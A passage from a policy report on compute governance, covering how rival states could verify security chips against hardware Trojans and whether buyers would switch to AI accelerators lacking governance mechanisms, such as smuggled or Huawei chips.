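1. The parties agree on an open design, perhaps based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, and each party's engineers search it for flaws and hidden functions.
2. Each party independently synthesises the design, meaning that it uses software to turn the code into logic gates and then a layout.
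3. Foundries in different countries manufacture the chips.
4. The parties jointly pick finished chips at random.
5. Each party's laboratory takes some of them apart and images them. Inspectors use non-destructive methods on the rest.
6. The approved chips generate their keys in front of all the parties.
7. Each device receives chips from several foundries, and the verifier accepts a result only if enough of them agree.

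Open publication does not guarantee security. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's implementation of a trusted platform module, which had a high security certification. The flaw was in the design, so any foundry that manufactured it perfectly would have reproduced the flaw.

Independent synthesis is difficult in practice because design software can produce different layouts from the same code. The parties would have to use the same software versions and settings, or check mathematically that the resulting circuits do the same thing. Baker and colleagues cite modern designs that use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for this work, though a security chip would need far fewer.

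Inspectors could also monitor the foundry during manufacture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and estimates that this could start within a year.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) reviews an alternative in which a trusted and an untrusted foundry each make part of every chip. This hides part of the layout from the untrusted foundry, which could otherwise easily find the best place for a Trojan. The method seems a poor fit here, because everyone can read an open design, and rival states would disagree about which foundry to trust.

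Field-programmable gate arrays might suit the parties better. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options* points out that these chips have a more uniform structure, which may make irregularities easier to spot. The parties can also load different but equivalent configurations, so a foundry cannot know which part of the chip will do the security work.

### What microscopes have found

The best evidence on inspection comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). The researchers milled and etched away the back of four chips and photographed the lowest layer, which holds the logic cells, with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared each cell with the layout file. The chips were genuine, but one team had secretly changed ten cells in each layout file, and the other team had to find the differences.

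| Process | Area imaged | Cells | Microscope time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The 65-nanometre chip was the easiest to inspect, at about 12 hours per square millimetre. The 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At the slower rate, inspecting a single layer of one 820 mm² AI accelerator would take three and a half years, and accelerators have much finer features. Dirt also matters more as features shrink. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that at 28 nanometres a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

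Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with improved software and found all 40 changes, including the three that the first team had missed. More seriously, they found that at every node some pairs of cells with opposite functions looked almost or exactly the same, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. The smallest node had the most such pairs. They swapped look-alike cells in Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses, to build a backdoor that gives an attacker privileges the processor should refuse. Inspection of the kind used in the 2023 study would not reveal the backdoor.

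Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers avoid cells that have a look-alike, which would have little effect on area or speed. An open security chip could adopt this rule from the start. The rule would not stop a foundry that changed the doping. Dorschel and colleagues left out that attack because nobody has a practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory. Some microscopy can reveal doping, but covering a whole chip would be expensive. A rival state's foundry could be this kind of attacker, so inspection has to be combined with manufacture in several countries.

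The wiring above the cells needs checking too. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping each of several copies down to a different layer and scanning them in parallel.

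### Checking chips without destroying them

Destructive imaging can't be used on the chips that go into service, so inspectors need a cheaper, non-destructive check for those. Power measurements can reveal some Trojans, but usually only ones that make up at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the chip, according to *Two Countermeasures*. On the 28-nanometre chip, that would be about 150 to 1,500 cells, whereas Puschner and colleagues changed single cells. Dorschel and colleagues report that X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator as a light source or have limited resolution.

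Infrared imaging is more practical. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified camera can photograph the transistor layer through the back of a chip if the package leaves that side bare. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* says the chip's package allows this. The images do not show individual gates, but bunniestudios explains that they can reveal any undeclared block of memory, where an attacker might hide malicious code. They would probably also expose a crude counterfeit.

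Chips can also change after inspection. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes a method that measures the impedance of a chip's power network. This impedance changes if someone probes, polishes or scratches the chip's surface. Inspectors could record the value when they approve a chip and measure it again on later visits.

The laboratories themselves might be careless or dishonest. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion, proposes testing them by mixing altered chips into the sample. It does not settle what should happen if a laboratory flags a chip that nobody admits to altering, though it suggests repeating the analysis in public, like a recount of votes.

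### How many chips to take apart

A mask for a chip of a few square millimetres holds many copies of the design, and an attacker could alter just one copy in a hundred. By the sampling formula, an inspector who took apart 300 finished chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming the microscope always reveals the change. If it revealed only 70% of changes, as in the 28-nanometre test, the chance would fall to about 88%. Sampling more chips would not help if the microscope could not reveal the change at all.

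At 65 nanometres, imaging the cell layer of 300 chips like the one in the table would take about 6,900 hours, or a month on ten microscopes. It would produce about 1,800 false alarms for people to check, compared with 108,000 at 28 nanometres. The 65-nanometre process therefore seems the better choice if the design fits.

### Generating keys and combining chips

Generating keys after inspection instead of at the foundry leaves the foundry with no keys to copy. A witnessed procedure for generating keys is called a key ceremony. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has held them since 2010, with volunteers from several countries as witnesses.

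A ceremony for a governance chip could work as follows, though the details are inferred. Each party uses its own equipment to feed a secret random number into the chip. The chip mixes these with a random number of its own, derives a private key and releases only the matching public key, which everyone records. If even one party keeps its number secret, the others cannot calculate the private key.

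A Trojan could still leak the key later. Many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and an altered chip could choose those numbers so that the signatures reveal the key. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message would close that channel.

The remaining protection is to use several chips. Petrie and Aarne propose three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and decide by majority. For attestation, each chip can sign separately and the verifier can count the signatures. For licensing, the votes have to be counted on the board, and a few simple components large enough to see could do this.

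With majority voting among chips from three foundries, one compromised foundry cannot forge a result, but two could. The third foundry should therefore be in a country that neither rival controls. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding suppliers might make sabotage easier, since one compromised processor could disrupt the accelerator. That risk is greatest if the device stops whenever the three chips disagree. Voting also does not protect secrecy, because each chip handles the same data and any one could leak it.

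### Photonic and analog accelerators

Photonic cores gain little from the finest manufacturing processes, because the channels that guide light are hundreds of nanometres wide. Many data converters are also made on older processes. GlobalFoundries offers a 45-nanometre process that puts transistors and light channels on one die, so a photonic company could build the governance circuit beside the cores. That process would not suit every product, since Lightmatter's control chips and TetraMem's analog chip use 12-nanometre processes.

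Putting the guarantee processor on the same mask as the accelerator improves security because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, nobody can then divert accelerators before the processor is added.

Inspecting the shared die would be harder than inspecting a separate security chip. The converters of the hypothetical five-core chip occupy about 128 mm², which would take 66 days to image at the 65-nanometre rate. Inspectors could concentrate on the governance circuit and the wires connecting it to the cores. The software also works by comparing the many copies of each digital cell, whereas analog circuits contain many shapes that appear only once. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that targeted imaging can still find analog Trojans.

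A shared die also comes from a single foundry, and photonic processes differ so much that moving a design to another foundry would mean redoing much of it. That rules out voting among foundries. For export control, where the government mainly needs to trust a foundry it chooses, the shared die seems the better option. For an agreement between rivals, separate security chips from several foundries, in the same package as the core, would be more convincing.

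### A trusted chip beside an untrusted accelerator

A perfectly made security chip can still sign false information if it gets that information from the accelerator. For example, an altered accelerator could report only half of its operations. Baker and colleagues add that a root of trust built into a larger chip might be a decoy that isn't really connected to the rest of it. The security chip therefore needs to measure or control something itself. On a photonic board, it could control the laser's power supply, which even a slow chip can do.

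Monitoring data traffic is much more demanding. If a mature-node chip runs at 500 MHz and each of its encryption circuits processes 16 bytes per cycle, each circuit handles 8 gigabytes a second. The chip would need 13 circuits for a 100-gigabyte-a-second network card and 113 for an H100's 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink traffic, as well as enough connections to carry the data. A fast, untrusted chip could do the encryption instead, while the trusted chip held the master keys and rechecked a random 1% of the traffic, or 9 gigabytes a second for NVLink. The fast chip would then have access to the traffic keys, so this arrangement can detect false records but cannot guarantee secrecy.

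### Whether rivals need a shared chip at all

Neither the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* nor MIRI's design needs a chip that both sides trust. The gateway does need random numbers that neither side controls, because some fields in network packets must be unpredictable for security, and an owner who chose their values could hide data there. The two sides generate these numbers together in a "coin flip". Typically, each side publishes a hash of its random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the result. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

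The history of arms control supports this approach. Researchers have tried for about three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear states would both accept for treaty inspections, but they have succeeded only with very simple circuits. A permit checker with a few thousand gates might be simple enough, but a guarantee processor that interprets an accelerator's instructions almost certainly is not.

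Both designs need guarded buildings, and neither can stop an accelerator or locate one that has left the site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it workable to combine narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. For large sites under a treaty, redundant checks by each side's own equipment look quicker and safer than a shared chip. A shared chip is more useful for accelerators scattered among many small sites, such as a few photonic cards in each of a hundred offices, where guards would cost more than the hardware.

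## Judging whether users will switch to hardware without the mechanisms

A security chip that every government trusted would still fail if the people it was meant to constrain used accelerators without one. They could keep using chips made before a rule required it, buy smuggled ones, buy from a country that does not apply the rule, or buy a kind of chip that the rule does not cover. The table compares these options in H100-equivalents, a unit for totaling different chips by their 8-bit speed. Most figures are estimates by Epoch AI.

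| Option | Size (H100-equivalents) | Price | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | about 22 million at the end of 2025 | already paid | close to the best for a few years |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 into China in 2024 and 2025 | about 1.5 to 2 times the normal price | same as legal chips |
| Huawei's chips | 880,000 in 2026 | about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT | about half an H100 |
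| Analog and photonic processors | none in use for training large models | no comparable price | small devices and co-processors |

### Chips already sold

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the total was about 22 million. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. At this pace, the computing power outside a rule would roughly double with each year of delay, without any action by the owners.

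Firmware could add a mechanism to some of these chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, adding location checks to Nvidia's chips might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months.

Old chips also become less useful for frontier work, probably within about four years. This helps a regulator who wants to know about the most advanced models, but not one who enforces a fixed compute threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed do 10^25 operations in about a month, and they could still do so in 2032 if they still work.

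### Smuggled chips

Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips probably comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so they add up to 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power at the time. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

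Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, giving a median of about 700,000. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both estimates draw on some of the same press reports.

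The evidence is also concentrated in two cases, which make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases cover between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

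Evidence from the Chinese market is less complete. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers' claims were true.

Epoch AI estimates that these chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

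A smuggled chip still contains whatever its maker built into it, so an offline licence would stop it from working wherever it is used, while a location ping would only reveal that it had gone missing. Smugglers would therefore pay more for older chips than for new ones with a licence check, though this is an inference, since no chips with such a check exist yet.

Buyers can change how they get chips within about a year. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, reports that after the United States cracked down on smuggling, Chinese developers increasingly rented chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users. The Chinese developer Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Renting undermines hardware-enabled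 mechanisms less than smuggling does, because the chip stays with an owner whom a regulator can reach.

### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and each has about a seventh of the rated performance.

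The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an accelerator's logic. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

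Whether the Ascend 950DT or Nvidia's B300 is the better buy depends on the job. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300. Matching the B300's 4-bit speed would take almost seven Ascends, costing $135,000. But much of the work of generating text depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and two Ascends match one B300 on that measure for the same $40,000. Nvidia's better software probably shifts both comparisons in its favor in practice.

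The best public measure of what Huawei has installed comes from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used the rooftop cooling equipment at a site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power, and from that its chips. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

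The site looks much more capable when measured against a legal threshold instead of against Colossus. It can do about 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. If its 16-bit speed is half that and training runs at 40% of the peak, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under four days and 10^26 in about five weeks. A rival far behind the frontier can therefore still train models that a compute rule was meant to cover.

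Running trained models on Huawei's chips is already a commercial business. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek serves substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware. In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, with about 138 tokens a second after that. The requests were long, but 97% of their input came from a cache of earlier results, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网). The same article reports that a fully loaded card processing prompts would earn about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices. That would cover the card price Epoch AI assumes in about seven weeks, before accounting for electricity, other equipment and idle time.

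The evidence on training is weaker. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats that claim as an open question. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They consider that software mature, whereas Epoch AI puts it years behind Nvidia's. A large training run on Ascend chips that outsiders can check would do much to settle the disagreement.

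Several Chinese companies besides Huawei supply AI chips. In September Alibaba's chief executive called the company's Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). But Alibaba, Cambricon, Biren and Baidu compete with Huawei for scarce domestic memory, so their chips probably add less to China's total than the number of suppliers suggests.

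### Beijing's own push

China's government has its own reasons for wanting domestic chips. In 2025 it publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, a concern that American proposals for tracking chips appear to have fuelled. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors.

Beijing has since restricted imports of the H200, a chip that Washington had approved for ten Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong this autumn because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and by that measure the unused stock nearly equals two years of smuggled chips. Nvidia has now stopped shipping the H200 to China.

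The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that China wants to push Nvidia out in the long term but still needs its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). This fits the partial approvals, since several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

### Analog and photonic processors

No analog or photonic processor trains large models today, so a developer could not use one to avoid a rule on GPUs. Of the products described earlier, Q.ANT's photonic co-processor comes closest to data-centre use, and it is still in a pilot.

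The target speed of EnCharge's analog card is about a tenth of an H100's 8-bit speed. Ten cards would match one H100 on paper but would still lack the fast links that training needs.

The legal gap for these chips is easier to close than the gap for Huawei's. Q.ANT is German, and EnCharge, TetraMem and Lightmatter are American, so the governments most likely to adopt a chip rule could amend it to cover them. The gap would be harder to close if a Chinese company built a competitive photonic accelerator. American controls on chipmaking equipment would restrain such a company less than they restrain Huawei, because photonic cores do not need the finest processes. Its accelerators would still need fast memory, which is Huawei's main shortage. These last points are inferences from how the hardware works.

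### The argument that mandates push buyers away

Nvidia and its trade associations have the most to lose if buyers switch. Transformer reports that Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as the same problem because both could make foreign customers trust it less, which could reduce its market share. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the industry group TechNet warned Congress that tracking requirements could come at too great a cost without achieving their goals.

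The full argument is that foreign governments would suspect a chip with a mandated mechanism of serving Washington and buy from Huawei instead. The revenue would help Huawei improve its chips. The governed chips would eventually lose market share, so the mandate would weaken the influence it depended on. This argument has particular force with the White House, which wants other countries to rely on American AI infrastructure.

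Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), but this doesn't show that users will switch to avoid governance mechanisms. No law yet requires such a mechanism on any chip. The three companies are reacting to American limits on access, and being refused a chip is a much stronger reason to switch than being offered one that reports its location.

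China is therefore a poor test of whether users will switch to hardware without the mechanisms. The buyers who matter are in countries that can choose between suppliers, such as India, Brazil or the Gulf states, and there is little evidence about how they would react.

For training, a mechanism would have to be very burdensome before Huawei's Ascend chips became the cheaper choice. Slowing a B300 by 5% would cost the buyer about $2,000 worth of computing, while matching the B300 with Ascends would cost an extra $95,000. For text generation, even a small burden could matter, because the two cost about the same per unit of memory bandwidth.

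Huawei also has few chips to offer. If it exported a quarter of this year's output, it would supply about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's shipments. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that export controls should therefore stay in place. The same figures support the view that a mandate would cost American companies little for the next few years.

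**Software.** Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving to another system takes time and engineers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. This barrier to switching is weakening. The code that DeepSeek published in December runs on both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and anyone may reuse it, so a company that adopts it for inference has done part of the work of switching.

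If a rule covered only Nvidia, buyers could switch to AMD or to Google's TPUs, which are now on sale. A rule that applied to every accelerator above a performance threshold would prevent this. It would be stronger if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands applied it too, because most advanced chips depend on their factories, memory or equipment. Huawei has also depended on suppliers in these countries. A teardown of last year's Ascend 910C found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korean companies.

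Buyers have little reason to avoid mechanisms that benefit them. Cloud customers already pay for attestation and enclaves to protect their data, and Google reportedly tracks its own TPUs to guard against theft. An off-switch controlled by a foreign government gives the hardware's owner no such benefit. The argument that buyers will switch to hardware without the mechanisms is therefore strongest against offline licensing and weakest against attestation. Location checks fall somewhere in between, and much would depend on who ran the landmarks.

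### How long the rival needs

Ansari cites estimates that the more demanding mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to spread. If development began now, they would finish spreading between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The spread can be checked with a simple calculation. If the world's stock of computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and nobody retires old chips, then the share of the stock that makers shipped in the last n years is

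1 − g^(−n)

According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's output will slightly more than double each year through 2028. If output doubles each year (g = 2), chips with the mechanism would make up half of the stock after one year and 94% after four.

| | If development takes 18 months | If development takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| First chips with the mechanism | mid-2028 | end of 2030 |
| Half of the stock | mid-2029 | end of 2031 |
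| 94% of the stock | mid-2032 | end of 2034 |

The calculation may be optimistic because it assumes the market will keep doubling. If growth slowed to 30% a year, the share after four years would be only 65%.

How long a rival needs to catch up depends on what catching up means. If it means matching Nvidia's best chip, Huawei will not do so this decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, because China probably won't make its own advanced chip-printing machines before then. Huawei is trying to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its first Ascend chip built this way comes only in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start doing so.

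The gap could close much sooner if a rival's chips only have to be good enough for a buyer who dislikes the mechanism. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. It would arrive a few months after the first governed chips, even on the faster schedule. Supply would still limit how many buyers could switch. Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 from domestic memory, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 under a very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production.

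On the faster schedule, a mandate could cover most of the stock before Huawei had enough chips to attract many foreign buyers. On the slower one, the first governed chips would go on sale just as Epoch AI's forecast ends, and Huawei's supply might already be growing quickly. Ansari, looking at manufacturing, similarly concludes that the mechanisms will take about as long to build and spread as a few companies will continue to dominate chip production. Firmware location checks avoid most of this delay, which is a good reason to begin with them even though they are less secure.

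### Signs that switching has begun

If users began to avoid chips with the mechanisms, prices would probably change before sales did. If a second-hand H200 without a mechanism sold for more than an equally fast new chip with one, in a country where both were legal, buyers would be paying to avoid the mechanism. The premium on smuggled chips in China is not evidence of this, because it mostly reflects scarcity.

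Huawei's foreign customers could also show whether users will switch. TechNode reported on December 1 that Huawei Cloud had begun offering its Ascend 950 computing service overseas. A purchase by a company that could have bought Nvidia's chips would be much stronger evidence of willingness to switch than one by a company that could not. The budgets of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would become useful evidence if the United States and China both reopened trade in Nvidia's chips and the companies still bought domestic ones.

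Chinese memory production is the earliest indicator of the supply of Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI's model assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will be starting 30,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT runs well ahead of that, the forecast of Huawei's output is too low.

A published training run in which an analog or photonic chip does most of the arithmetic, at a scale where GPUs are normally used, would be a strong sign that users will switch to such chips. An order from a data-centre operator for thousands of photonic processors would be an equally strong sign, especially if the maker had chosen a planar controller that keeps the product outside 3A090.
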